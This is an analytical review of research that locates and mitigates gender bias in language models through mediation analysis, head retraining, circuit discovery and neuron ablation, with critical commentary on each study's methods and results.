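The approximation works because each separate effect is small. If the effects multiply, the last column of the table should therefore be close to the first. It is fairly close for GPT2-small, with 4.7 against 4.0. The sum is about a quarter below the predicted value for GPT2-medium, well above it for GPT2-distil, and only about half of it for the two largest versions.

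Multiplication therefore explains most of the apparent synergy, but the fit is poor. The two columns never differ by much more than a factor of two on the logarithmic scale, but such differences are large on the original scale. Even for GPT2-small, a sum of 4.0 would predict a joint effect of about 54, half the actual effect.

The check is also rough because the published figures are averages of ratios. The three invented professions from the discussion of the total effect have effects of 25, 93 and 1,309. The average effect is 476, and ln(1 + 476) is about 6.2. Computing ln(1 + effect) for each profession first and then averaging gives only 5.0. The values in the last column are therefore too high as benchmarks, by an amount that depends on how much the effects vary between prompts.

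A second problem works in the opposite direction and presumably makes the published sums too high for a fair comparison. The embedding alone produces the whole joint effect, so if its coordinates multiplied, their effects alone should add up to the logarithm. The published sums also include every later layer. A stripe that runs through three layers therefore adds nearly the same effect three times, but contributes to the joint effect only once.

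The shortfall in GPT2-large and GPT2-xl is surprising because their sums are lower even though deeper models have more layers to count repeatedly. Finlayson and colleagues found a similar pattern for verb agreement, where the largest effect in each layer was always smaller in larger models. Spreading the information over more neurons would not explain a lower sum if the effects multiplied, since many small factors can have the same product as a few large ones. Perhaps there is real synergy, with later layers hardly responding when one coordinate changes but responding strongly when many change together.

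Uneven prompts might also explain the shortfall. For this to hold in GPT2-xl, a typical prompt would need a total effect of about 17 or less, while the average was 225. That gap is large but not implausible for this set of prompts.

A better test would use only the 768 coordinates of the embedding. For each prompt, it would add up the logarithms of the separate effects and compare the sum with the logarithm of the total effect. Vig and colleagues compare only averages over all prompts and sums over all layers. Their figures show that neurons' effects are not additive on the proportional scale, a much weaker result than showing that neurons amplify one another.

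### The neurons behind "person"

Vig and colleagues repeated the measurements with the gender-neutral edit, which changes "nurse" to "person" and compares "they" with "he". In GPT2-medium, the strongest neurons in each layer had smaller effects than with "man" and "woman", and the effects were spread across all layers, rising slightly towards the later middle layers. In GPT2-small, the 100 neurons with the largest effects came from the embedding and the first nine layers, with only about 30 in the embedding or the first layer.

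The paper takes this as evidence that GPT-2's embeddings lack gender-neutral information and that the model hasn't learned a distinct, sparse representation of gender-neutral references. The first inference is too strong. Replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "person" produces the entire total effect, so the embedding must contain whatever makes "they" more likely after "person". The even spread shows only that few coordinates of the embedding have much effect alone. And 30 out of 100 is still about twice the share expected from two layers out of thirteen.

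The second inference is more plausible, but the smaller effects may not reflect how GPT-2 represents neutral references. This edit has a much smaller total effect than the gendered one, so there is less for any neuron to mediate. The plural use of "they" also makes the result harder to interpret.

Researchers have since looked for neutral neurons directly. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) treats feminine, masculine and neutral as three separate categories. It deactivates the neurons identified for a category and tests whether the model can rewrite a sentence in a target form without changing its meaning. Its dataset has 8,600 sentences for each category, so it does not rely on one pair of words, "person" and "they", to represent neutrality.

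### A different pattern in other models

The sharp drop after the first layer seems to be particular to GPT-2. Vig and colleagues also measured neurons in Transformer-XL, XLNet, BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, and none showed the same pattern. In four of them, the effects declined more or less gradually towards zero, with some fluctuation. In Transformer-XL, they rose steadily through the first third of the layers. The effects in some of the models also varied much more than in GPT-2. Vig and colleagues say they have no compelling theory for these differences.

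The decline towards zero is expected from the architecture. These models also predict the pronoun at a different position from the profession word, so a change in the last layer comes too late to affect the prediction. The differences in the earlier layers are harder to interpret, partly because the edit has little effect in some of these models. The total effect on Professions is 36.2 for Transformer-XL but only 0.73 for the base version of XLNet.

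Transformer-XL is the clearest exception to the pattern of early neurons having the largest effects, because its strongest single neurons are in higher layers. Swapping its whole embedding also produces the entire total effect. The early peak in GPT-2 therefore reflects how that model distributes information across individual neurons, rather than where language models in general store gender bias.

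## Repeating the analysis, and retraining the heads it finds

Vig and colleagues measured neurons on the Professions prompts and attention heads on WinoBias and Winogender, so their results don't show which heads carry gender information from "nurse" to the end of "The nurse said that". In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023), Chintam, Beloch and colleagues measured the attention heads of GPT2-small on prompts of this kind. They then retrained the heads they had found to see whether this would make the model less biased.

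### Swapping a head's output at the last word

Chintam and colleagues filled the 17 Professions templates with 299 professions, which gives 5,083 prompts. As in the 2020 study, each prompt has a counterpart in which "man" or "woman" replaces the profession. The mediator is a head's output at the last word. To measure a head's natural indirect effect (NIE), they inserted, for example, its output from "The man said that" into a run on "The nurse said that".

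Both prompts end with the same word, so this swap doesn't require the profession to be a single token. That is presumably why the list is longer than the 2020 study's 169 professions.

Vig and colleagues had swapped attention weights instead of outputs. The two swaps are similar on WinoBias, but on Professions they can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a head at "that" gives 0.6 of its attention to the profession word, whether that word is "nurse" or "man". Swapping its weights changes nothing, so its NIE would be zero. Swapping its output replaces a transformed copy of "nurse" with a transformed copy of "man", which could reverse the model's choice of pronoun.

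### Three ways to choose the heads

The first method was mediation analysis with top-k selection. Chintam and colleagues ranked all 144 heads by their individual NIE and kept the top ten, because the effects quickly became small further down the ranking.

Automated circuit discovery (ACDC), which Arthur Conmy and colleagues developed in 2023, tests connections instead of components. It treats GPT-2 as a graph in which an edge runs from one component to another if the second uses what the first has added to the residual stream. The algorithm works through the edges one at a time:

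1. Replace what passes along the edge with its value from the counterpart prompt.
2. Measure the difference between the probabilities of the two pronouns.
3. If the difference has changed by less than 0.01, discard the edge. Otherwise keep it.

The remaining edges form a circuit, a subgraph that reproduces the model's behaviour on the task. This circuit also contained MLP layers and embeddings, so Chintam and colleagues used only its attention heads in the comparison.

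The third method, DiffMask+, is their own adaptation of the learned mask that De Cao and colleagues had used on an LSTM. Each head $i$ gets a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1, and the model runs with a blend of the head's two outputs:

$$h_i' = (1 - m_i)\,h_i + m_i\,\tilde{h}_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the head's output on the original prompt and $\tilde{h}_i$ its output on the counterpart. Training adjusts the distribution of all 144 numbers together to make the following sum small:

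$$\frac{\tilde{p}(\text{stereotypical})}{\tilde{p}(\text{anti-stereotypical})} + \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{heads with } m_i \neq 0] - 10\big) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, \tilde{p})$$

The first term is small when the blended model prefers the anti-stereotypical pronoun. The second penalises using more than ten heads. The third is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the blended model's predictions over the whole vocabulary have moved from the original ones. ($\lambda$ and $\beta$ set the weight of the two penalties.)

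A mask trained this way can account for overlap between heads, which top-k ignores, and it avoids the repeated measurements of greedy selection. DiffMask+ uses only replacement values from the counterpart prompt, or blends of the values from both prompts, whereas the original DiffMask learns its own.

All three methods had five of their top ten heads in common, whereas three random sets of ten would share about 0.05 heads on average. Four of the DiffMask+ heads appeared in neither of the other sets. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the third term is responsible, since the other two methods don't penalise changes to the rest of the vocabulary.

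The agreement is good evidence that which heads lead doesn't depend much on the search method. It is weaker evidence that the same heads would lead on other sentences, because all three methods used the same prompts and the same kind of swap.

### Why the heads moved to later layers

Most of the selected heads are in the last four of GPT-2's twelve layers, whereas the leading heads in the 2020 study are in the middle layers. Chintam and colleagues attribute the difference to the prompts. But they also swapped the heads' outputs, while the 2020 study swapped attention weights, so either change, or both, could be the cause. Swapping weights on Professions and outputs on WinoBias would separate the effects of the two changes.

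The prompts should account for at least some of the shift. GPT-2 predicts the pronoun in a Professions prompt from the vector at the last word, so even a head in the final layer can affect the prediction directly. In the WinoBias sentence about the nurse and the farmer, GPT-2 chooses between "caring" and "screaming" one word after the pronoun, at "was". Information that a head copies to "she" can affect this choice only if a head in a later layer copies it to "was". Layer 11 is the last layer, so its heads must have zero effect on this sentence. Only one layer follows layer 10, and only two follow layer 9.

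What the researchers swapped may also matter. A late head that always attends to the profession word would have a large effect in the 2023 measurement, but no effect if they had swapped its attention weights.

The two results are compatible because the heads do different things. The middle-layer heads help link a pronoun to one of two people, and the late heads move the gender associated with a profession to the position where GPT-2 predicts the pronoun. Chintam and colleagues think the late heads collect information that earlier MLP layers added at the profession word.

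### Retraining ten heads

If these heads introduce the bias, changing them should reduce it. Chintam and colleagues trained GPT2-small further on the balanced version of BUG, which contains 25,844 natural sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. In each experiment they updated only one part of the model. They repeated every experiment with five random seeds and averaged the results.

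They measured bias in three ways, each time counting how often GPT-2 preferred the stereotypical version. A score of 0.5 means no preference.

- CrowS-Pairs consists of pairs of sentences, one more stereotypical than the other. Its gender section covers more than occupations.
- The WinoBias sentences were those whose grammar determines whom the pronoun refers to (Type 2), unlike the ambiguous ones in the 2020 study.
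- The Professions prompts were the ones that had served to find the heads.

They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity shows how poorly a model predicts text, so an increase means the model's general ability has declined. In the table, a positive bias figure means less stereotyping than in the original GPT-2.

| Retrained part | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Professions | Rise in perplexity |
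|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | −1.4% | 4.6% | 2.3% | 44.2% |
| Last four attention layers | −0.2% | 4.2% | 3.2% | 12.6% |
| Ten random heads | −0.2% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 17.0% |
| Ten heads from mediation analysis | 3.5% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 16.6% |
| Ten heads from DiffMask+ | 4.8% | 0.9% | 2.9% | 17.5% |

CrowS-Pairs provides the best evidence that which heads are retrained matters. Retraining the located heads reduced stereotyping, while retraining ten other heads did not. The score fell modestly, from 0.58 to 0.56 with the mediation heads and 0.55 with the DiffMask+ heads, which removes roughly a quarter to a third of the excess over 0.5.

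On WinoBias, retraining the located heads helped slightly less than retraining random ones, and neither gain is statistically significant. This is surprising because WinoBias, like the prompts used to identify the heads, is about occupations, while CrowS-Pairs is broader. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the tests cover implicit and explicit forms of gender bias, which different components may represent. Retraining the last four attention layers improved WinoBias by 4.2%, so changes in late layers can affect it. The weak result for the located heads is therefore not necessarily due to the middle-layer heads from 2020 not being retrained.

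Retraining also had a weaker effect on Professions than one might expect. GPT-2 preferred the stereotypical pronoun in 84% of these prompts before retraining and in 82% or 81% afterwards. Retraining the ten heads with the largest indirect effects on a prediction can therefore be a poor way to change it, at least with this training text.

Retraining the located heads harmed the model's general ability about as much as retraining random heads, raising perplexity by about 17% in both cases. The increase probably comes from training on BUG, whose sentences differ from Wikipedia articles, rather than from the choice of the ten heads. Retraining the full model raised perplexity by 44%, but retraining the last four attention layers raised it by only 12.6%, although they contain 48 heads. Retraining those layers also did better than retraining the located heads on WinoBias and Professions. Searching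 for individual heads improved the result only on CrowS-Pairs.

The published results also include a row for the attention heads chosen by ACDC, which is identical to the mediation row in all seven measures. The paper doesn't explain the match. The two methods can't have chosen the same ten heads, because the paper reports that DiffMask+ shares five of its ten heads with both methods and four with neither, which leaves one head that only one of them chose. The most likely explanation is a copying error, so the two rows should count as one result.

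### Removing part of a head

A simpler alternative to retraining a head is to set its output to zero, but the head may also have other useful functions. In *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, Jahan (2026) tried removing only part of the output. For each head, she compared the outputs for sentence pairs that differ in their gendered pronouns, found the four directions in which those outputs differed most, and subtracted the output's components along those directions.

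In GPT-2, doing this to 20 heads reduced the average gap between the probabilities of the two pronoun forms on WinoBias from 15.34 to 9.78 percentage points and raised perplexity from 71.35 to 75.59. Setting the top 20 heads to zero left a slightly larger gap, 10.50 points, and raised perplexity to 96.31. The increase in perplexity therefore depended heavily on how the heads were modified. The head rankings were nearly the same for both methods, so they can't explain much of the difference.

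It is less clear whether this reduces stereotyping. The four directions distinguish "he" from "she", so removing them may remove information about gender in general. Jahan also used WinoBias to rank the heads, find the directions and measure the result. On StereoSet, a separate test, GPT-2's preference for stereotypical sentences rose slightly, from 60.16% to 61.68%. She didn't compare the chosen heads with random ones and doesn't claim a causal explanation.

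### What debiasing changes inside GPT-2

In *What Changed?*, Jeoung and Diesner (2022) applied mediation analysis to copies of GPT2-small that they had already debiased, rather than using it to decide what to change. They trained one copy with counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), which swaps the gendered words in the training text, so that "her study" becomes "his study". They trained another with more dropout, which randomly switches off some of a model's internal values during training and can weaken associations between words. They also fine-tuned the original and both debiased copies on the Jigsaw dataset to detect toxic comments.

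The total effect on Professions was 2.87 for the original model, 2.05 after CDA and 1.86 after dropout. Dropout used the same texts as CDA without exchanging any words, so at least part of the decline may come from further training or from dropout itself rather than from balancing the genders.

After fine-tuning on toxic comments, the total effect was only 0.12 for the original and 0.12 and 0.09 for the two debiased copies. Jeoung and Diesner interpret this as a reduction in bias, but more likely the model had partly lost its ability to choose pronouns. A total effect of 0.12 means that changing "engineer" to "woman" raises the ratio of "she" to "he" by an average of 12%. A model with no stereotype about engineers should still respond strongly to the word "woman". The fine-tuning trained GPT-2 to classify comments and did nothing to preserve its next-word predictions.

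The sizes of the total effects also call for caution. For the original model, the published averages are 3.96 for male-typed professions, 30.23 for female-typed ones and 2.87 overall, but an overall average can't be lower than both group averages. The 2020 study found a total effect of 112.3 for the same model, although it used 17 templates instead of four.

In every version, the neurons with the largest indirect effects were in the embedding and the first layer. Debiasing and fine-tuning also changed the effects most there. Jeoung and Diesner infer that gender bias may originate in those layers and recommend that future work focus on them. But the embedding's joint effect always equals the total effect, so any training that reduces one must reduce the other by the same amount, even if it changes only the last layer.

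The leading attention heads changed between versions. On WinoBias, the top three were in layer 0 for the original GPT-2, in layers 1 and 5 after CDA, and in layer 10 after fine-tuning on toxic comments. If this is right, a list of bias-related heads may be valid only for the exact model analyzed.

But the result for the original model doesn't match the 2020 study, which used the same model and dataset and ranked heads 5-8, 5-10 and 4-6 highest. When two measurements of one unchanged model disagree this much, differences between changed models are hard to interpret. The mismatch may come from how the bias score was calculated. Jeoung and Diesner's example for WinoBias divides the probability of the stereotypical continuation by that of the anti-stereotypical one, the reverse of the usual bias score. If their calculation did the same, it would have reversed the ranking of heads for each sentence.

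Head 5-10 is among the top three heads in the CDA model. In "The driver transported the housekeeper to job because she", it gives about half of its attention to the second part of "housekeeper". When "he" replaces "she", that share falls to about a fifth. So the head still attends more to the stereotypical person after "she" than after "he", even though the model was trained to be less biased. This is based on a single pair of sentences.

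### Connections in GPT-2 and Llama-2

Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, looked for the edges that carry bias in GPT2-small, GPT2-large and Llama-2. Testing every edge separately would take too long, so they used edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much the bias score would change if an edge carried its value from another prompt. It covers all the edges with only two forward passes and one backward pass. For gender, a typical prompt was "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded". In the other prompt, they replaced "doctor" with "broadcaster", because the models' predictions after that word were the most neutral.

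Chandna and colleagues also replaced the values on the 400 top-ranked edges in GPT2-small, the top 1,000 in GPT2-large and the top 3,000 in Llama-2. They then measured gender bias with two sentence templates and tested how well the models judged whether sentences are grammatical and recognised names of people, places and organisations.

| Model | Reduction in gender bias | Loss on grammar judgements | Loss on name recognition |
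|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 20–22% | 1–3% | 3% |
| GPT2-large | 1–3% | 6–10% | 0.2–1% |
| Llama-2 | 25–29% | 6–7% | 4–6% |

The edges clearly affect more than bias, and in GPT2-large the intervention harmed grammar judgements more than it reduced bias. The main results don't include a comparison with the same number of randomly chosen edges.

The bias that Chandna and colleagues describe as highly localised seems more spread out in their own figures. They had to replace about 40% of the edges in GPT2-small and Llama-2, and 60% in GPT2-large, before the bias score fell by 90%. The important edges were mainly in layers 2 to 6 in GPT2-small, but in Llama-2 they were spread over fourteen layers (0 to 11, 30 and 31).

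They also found that fine-tuning on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to the test sentences, noticeably changed the set of most important edges in all three models. The published comparison used prompts about nationality, such as "Afghan people are so", and the result may differ for gender. The finding still supports Jeoung and Diesner's suggestion that a map of bias-related components can become outdated after further training, and it doesn't depend on their questionable ranking of heads.

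### Attention that differs, and heads that researchers changed

Some recent work only compares attention patterns. Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, studied whether chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before it answers, reduces gender bias. Their attention analysis covers three models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each question offered a stereotypical answer, an anti-stereotypical answer and an option such as "Cannot be determined". For every head, they calculated a weighted logarithm of the ratio of attention to the stereotypical words to attention to the anti-stereotypical ones.

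A few clusters of heads stood out. In the 7-billion-parameter model, which has 28 layers, they were in layer 8 and layers 14 to 17. These heads attended more to the stereotypical words when the model gave the stereotypical answer, more to the anti-stereotypical words when it gave the opposite answer, and about equally to both when it chose neither. Chain-of-thought prompting made the attention more balanced overall but didn't reliably reduce bias in the answers.

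Pearman and colleagues conclude that these heads appear to be decisive in choosing the answer. The data can't establish this, because the researchers never changed a head. The heads may cause the choice, or they may attend to words that other components have already favoured. The researchers also trained probes to predict the model's answer from its internal vectors, and these worked well even in layers with little biased attention. This result fits the second possibility at least as well as the first.

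In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) counted how often each of the 1,024 heads in Mistral 7B gave its highest attention to particular pairs of occupation and pronoun in WinoBias. The pattern hardly changed when they turned the plain sentences into questions with instructions, which may explain why the model's biases also hardly changed. They then took the heads with the most biased attention and replaced their outputs with average values.

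They measured selection bias, which for each occupation is the difference between how often the model chooses that occupation with a male pronoun in the sentence and with a female one. They then averaged the sizes of these differences over occupations.

| Heads replaced | Selection bias, all sentences | Grammar settles the answer | Ambiguous sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 34.06% | 22.40% | 45.72% |
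| 1 | 31.46% | 18.25% | 44.70% |
| 5 | 27.83% | 13.05% | 42.78% |
| 10 | 26.95% | 12.66% | 41.54% |
| 20 | 30.97% | 17.19% | 44.78% |

Replacing ten heads nearly halved the bias where the grammar determines the answer, and accuracy on anti-stereotypical sentences rose from 74% to 84%. Where the grammar doesn't determine the answer, the bias fell by less than a tenth. The intervention seems to have made Mistral follow the grammar more closely without removing much of the stereotype it relies on otherwise.

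Replacing twenty heads worked less well than replacing ten. Some of the additional heads may have counteracted the bias or helped with the grammar. The published results don't include replacing random heads, so it's unclear how much of the improvement depends on choosing these ten.

### How much random heads can vary

*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) shows why that comparison matters. It tests DiffHeads, a recent method for finding bias heads, on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The method prompts a model with questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, and counts an answer as unfair if the model picks a group and fair if it declines to. It scores each head's contribution separately for the two kinds of answer, then switches off the heads that score highly only for the unfair ones.

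Alam switched off ten such heads and tested the models on 80 new questions. Qwen's proportion of unfair answers rose from 0.76 to 0.78. Switching off a second set of heads, chosen using another reading of the method's formula, raised it to 0.87. For Llama, switching off one set raised the proportion from 0.71 to 0.80. Switching off the other appeared to lower it to 0.58, but 31% of the answers no longer fitted either category. Alam took this as a sign of damage to the model and excluded the result.

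He also switched off random sets of ten heads from the same layers. In Qwen, the resulting proportions ranged from 0.64 to 1.00. A researcher who tried only one random set could have concluded that random heads reduce bias, increase it or have no effect. Chintam and colleagues describe only one set of ten random heads in their retraining experiment. Retraining a head is gentler than switching it off, so the variation may well be smaller with retraining, but several random sets would have made their result on CrowS-Pairs more convincing.

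Alam checked that his experiment could detect an effect by switching off the heads that scored highly only for fair answers. Across both models, 21 answers changed from declining to answer to picking a group, and none changed the other way. The method can therefore find heads that matter for declining to answer, even though switching off the heads it labels as biased did not reduce bias.

The head scores also depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. When Alam asked the same questions with four different prompts, the choice of prompt explained 64% of the variation in the score. His reproduction used 60 questions to choose the heads, against 2,516 in the original, and he acknowledges that using fewer might have hidden a real effect. Unlike mediation analysis, DiffHeads scores heads by what they add to answers the model has already given, whereas Vig, Chintam and their colleagues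 chose heads by changing them and measuring the prediction.

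## Checking whether the effect is stereotype or knowledge of gender

The set-gender intervention changes "The nurse said that" to "The man said that", replacing a word that is stereotypically female with one that is male by definition. The total effect therefore includes GPT-2's response to both the stereotype and the definition. A good model of English should prefer "he" after "the man". If much of the total effect comes from that preference, some of the neurons that Vig and colleagues found may carry ordinary knowledge of gender.

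A NeurIPS reviewer came close to this objection, complaining that Vig and colleagues had not defined bias or connected the treatment effect to it. In their longer article, they describe the total effect as a proportional difference between two amounts of bias, one for a gendered reading and one for an ambiguous one. A score of 1 counts as unbiased, and the score after "man" is 13.1, so by this definition GPT-2 is heavily biased when it correctly follows "the man" with "he".

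### Splitting the effect in logarithms

Because the total effect is based on a ratio of two scores, its logarithm splits into one term for each prompt:

$$\ln(1 + \text{TE}) = \ln y(\text{man}) - \ln y(\text{nurse})$$

With scores of 13.1 and 0.14, this gives 2.57 + 1.97 = 4.54. So 57% of the effect comes from GPT-2's response to "man", and 43% from its stereotype about nurses.

On the original scale, the two parts multiply. A model with no stereotype about nurses but GPT-2's response to "man" would have a total effect of 12.1. A model with GPT-2's stereotype but no association between "man" and male gender would have a total effect of 1/0.14 − 1, or about 6.1. GPT-2 has both, and its total effect is 92.6.

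Vig and colleagues' check on their 17 templates gives a rough idea of how large an effect knowledge of gender alone would produce. On average, "he" was 21.9 times as likely as "she" after "man", and "she" was 17.2 times as likely as "he" after "woman". A model with those responses and no stereotypes would have an average total effect of about 21 for female-typed professions and 16 for male-typed ones. The average for GPT2-small is 112.3, so stereotypes must contribute a great deal, although a few extreme prompts may account for much of the excess.

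The logarithmic split depends on the debatable choice of 1 as the neutral score. Suppose GPT-2 tends to prefer "he" two to one after any word for a person, whatever the stereotype. The neutral score would then be 2, the stereotype about nurses would account for 2.66, and knowledge of "man" for only 1.88. The total would still be 4.54, because a general preference for "he" raises both scores by the same factor, which cancels. This is an advantage of the total effect over the raw score.

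### What the confound does to the neuron results

The indirect effects have the same problem. A neuron could have a value of 0 at every profession and 5 at "man". Copying the 5 into the nurse prompt might make "he" much more likely, which would give the neuron a large natural indirect effect (NIE). But the neuron plays no part in GPT-2's preference for "she" after "nurse", because its value there is already 0 and switching it off would change nothing.

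Chintam and colleagues also replaced professions with "man" and "woman", so the late-layer heads they found may partly encode factual gender. This might help explain why retraining those heads hardly changed the model's stereotypical choices on the same prompts.

The effect on WinoBias is much less likely to reflect knowledge of gender, because neither a nurse nor a farmer has a gender by definition. A model without stereotypes should favor the same continuation when "she" becomes "he". The total effect on WinoBias is therefore better evidence of stereotyping than the one on Professions. Still, the heads that produce it may not be specific to stereotypes. A head that links "she" to "nurse" might also link "she" to "aunt" in a sentence about an aunt and an uncle, in which case removing it would weaken both links.

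### The case for using "man" and "woman"

Choosing a definitional word made sense because its gender is clear in every template, whereas a second profession might have only a weak stereotype or one that varies between templates.

Within one template, knowledge of "man" also adds the same amount to the logarithm of the total effect for every female-typed profession. If the effect came only from knowledge of "man" and "woman", it would therefore not be larger for professions that people consider more gendered. This supports the authors' reading of the moderate correlation between the total effects and the crowdworkers' ratings.

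The correlation is also slightly confounded, because the summed ratings include the rating of how far a word is gendered by definition. Leaving out words such as "actress" removes most of the problem, but "congressman" and "landlord" seem to have been kept.

The total effect can show which professions GPT-2 stereotypes more strongly. It is less useful for finding the components responsible for the stereotyping, because a component can have a large indirect effect by carrying the part of the total effect that all the professions share.

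### GKnow: the same circuits for facts and stereotypes

*GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) tests whether a model uses different components for factual and stereotypical gender. Each example in its benchmark pairs a clue to a person's gender with an expected next word. The expected word is "she" after both "The sister is nice, isn't" and "The nurse is nice, isn't", but only in the first does it follow from the meaning of the noun. Other factual clues include names, pronouns and explicit words such as "woman". The stereotypical clues are occupations and adjectives, as in "The gender of the nurturing person is?" The full set has 91,490 examples, of which Veloso and Schütze used 6,992.

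They looked for circuits in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and in OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Like Chandna and colleagues, they estimated the importance of each edge from gradients, but they averaged the gradient over several steps between the two prompts. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ the score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

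Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the values that $u$ passes on under the original and counterpart prompts. The sum runs over $m = 5$ steps that move the word embeddings from the counterpart $z'$ to the original $z$, and each term measures how sensitive the model's performance $L$ is to the input of $v$ at that step. An edge scores highly if its value differs between the two prompts and the prediction depends on that value.

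For each task, Veloso and Schütze built a circuit from the highest-ranked edges, adding 10,000 at a time until it recovered at least 80% of the model's performance. They call this share faithfulness. Ten thousand edges are less than 1% of the edges in either model.

They then tested each circuit on the other tasks. In Llama, the circuit for predicting "male" or "female" from a stereotype had a faithfulness of 1.0 on predicting the same words from a pronoun, as in "She identifies as", meaning that it did this factual task as well as the whole model. Circuits for factually gendered nouns also did well on the matching stereotypical tasks, while circuits for names transferred worst.

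The circuits for predicting "male" or "female" were modestly more faithful on tasks with that kind of answer (77.2% on average) than on tasks that called for a pronoun (72.9%). A circuit from a task unrelated to gender would be a useful baseline, since any circuit with tens of thousands of edges may recover some general ability to complete sentences.

The circuit results also have the same confound as the 2020 study. Veloso and Schütze usually replaced "nurse" or "sister" with "male" to create a counterpart prompt, and they replaced masculine nouns with "woman". An edge that responds only to "male" can therefore score highly on both tasks. Some of the overlap between the stereotypical and factual circuits comes from using the same replacement word in both.

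### Switching off the stereotype neurons

In the second half of *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze used a method that doesn't depend on counterpart prompts. They ranked neurons inside the MLP layers by raising each one from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and adding up the effect on the probability of the expected word. They then switched off the neurons that mattered most for predicting gender from stereotypes, as someone trying to debias the model would.

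The table gives the probabilities of the expected word, the word for the opposite gender and a neutral word ("they" or "person"), each as a percentage of the three words' combined probability. For a stereotypical prompt, the expected word is the one that matches the stereotype.

| Model and change | Stereotypical prompts: expected | opposite | neutral | Factual prompts: expected | opposite | neutral |
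|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, unchanged | 67.7 | 28.9 | 3.4 | 91.5 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| Llama, 50 neurons set to zero | 47.0 | 23.8 | 29.2 | 79.9 | 12.4 | 7.8 |
| Llama, 50 neurons set to their average | 61.5 | 31.2 | 7.3 | 88.2 | 9.7 | 2.1 |
| OLMo, unchanged | 63.7 | 26.6 | 9.7 | 90.1 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| OLMo, 50 neurons set to their average | 49.8 | 32.8 | 17.5 | 57.5 | 25.0 | 17.5 |

Setting 50 neurons to zero in Llama lowers the share of the stereotypical word by over 20 points on the stereotypical prompts, but it also makes the model less accurate on the factual prompts. Llama preferred the correct word in every factual prompt before the change and in about 90% of them afterwards. Testing only the stereotypical prompts would have missed this loss of accuracy and made the debiasing look successful.

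The damage looks worse when measured by ratios, as in the 2020 study. On factual prompts, the expected word was 12.8 times as likely as the opposite one before the change and 6.5 times as likely after it. On stereotypical prompts, the ratio fell only from 2.3 to 2.0. Most of the probability that the stereotypical word lost went to the neutral word, and the balance between the genders barely changed. These ratios are approximate because they are calculated from average shares.

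OLMo lost more knowledge of gender than stereotype by either measure. The expected word fell by 14 points on stereotypical prompts and by 33 on factual ones.

Veloso and Schütze conclude that switching off neurons is an unreliable way to remove gender bias. The OLMo results support this, but the Llama results are less clear. Setting Llama's neurons to their average values lowered the stereotypical ratio to 2.0, the same as setting them to zero, but left the factual ratio at 9.1. Llama still preferred the correct word in 98.9% of the factual prompts, so part of the damage came from setting the neurons to zero.

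StereoSet might have missed the problem because its stereotype score improves when a model's preference between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical words becomes more even, and it doesn't measure factual gender separately. DiFair is a better test because it uses separate sentences for the two. On DiFair, setting ten neurons in Llama to zero narrowed the gap between masculine and feminine words from 45.6 to 40.3 points in sentences that specify a gender. In sentences that don't, where a gap is undesirable, it narrowed only from 6.5 to 5.8 points, which is not statistically significant.

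Two controls strengthen the neuron results. Switching off 50 random neurons in Llama had no significant effect. Veloso and Schütze also switched off 50 neurons that ranked highly for stereotypes but not for factual gender. If stereotypes relied on separate neurons, this should have reduced stereotyping without affecting factual gender. But no prediction changed, and the share of the stereotypical word rose slightly, from 67.7% to 68.0%.

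The model may still represent the two kinds of gender separately at first and combine them later. One of the shared neurons in OLMo, in layer 31 near the end of the model, directly lowers the scores of "she", "her" and "woman". Such a neuron would affect the prediction whether the clue was "nurse" or "sister", even if earlier layers handled those two words differently. Ranking neurons by their effect on the final word is likely to favour late neurons like this one.

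Switching off neurons can also damage more than the model's handling of gender. For one set of stereotypical pronoun prompts in OLMo, Veloso and Schütze counted the parts of speech among the ten most likely next words. Setting five neurons to zero cut the number of personal pronouns from 308 to 130, while base forms of verbs rose from 232 to 344. A verb is a wrong continuation of "The nurse is nice, isn't", so predicting one instead of "she" doesn't make the answer less biased.

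### Designs that would separate the two

The simplest remedy is to replace one profession with another. Changing "nurse" to "mechanic" gives

$$\ln(1 + \text{TE}) = \ln y(\text{mechanic}) - \ln y(\text{nurse})$$

where $y$ is still the probability of "he" divided by that of "she". Neither word has a gender by definition, so a model without stereotypes would have a total effect of zero, however well it understood "man". A general preference for "he" would still cancel. The 2020 list would allow 26 × 122 = 3,172 such pairs for each template.

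Chandna and colleagues did something similar when they replaced "doctor" with "broadcaster", but they used the replacement to rank edges. None of the later studies of GPT-2 described so far used this kind of replacement to measure single neurons or heads. Doing so would show whether the neurons that stood out in 2020 also matter when nobody in the prompts has a definite gender.

A profession swap can pick out a component that handles gender in general, not just stereotypes. To detect this, a researcher could measure each component again with a factual edit, such as changing "king" to "queen". A component with a large indirect effect in both measurements would carry general gender information, while one with a large effect only in the profession swap would be a better target for debiasing.

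Another option is to leave out the replacement word "man". In *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), Yuchen Cai and colleagues used causal tracing on GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They added noise to the word's embedding, then restored one internal state at a time to see how much of the bias returned. But the noise removes all the information about the word, including that a nurse is a person with a job. The same procedure would find an effect for "king", so it needs factual controls too.

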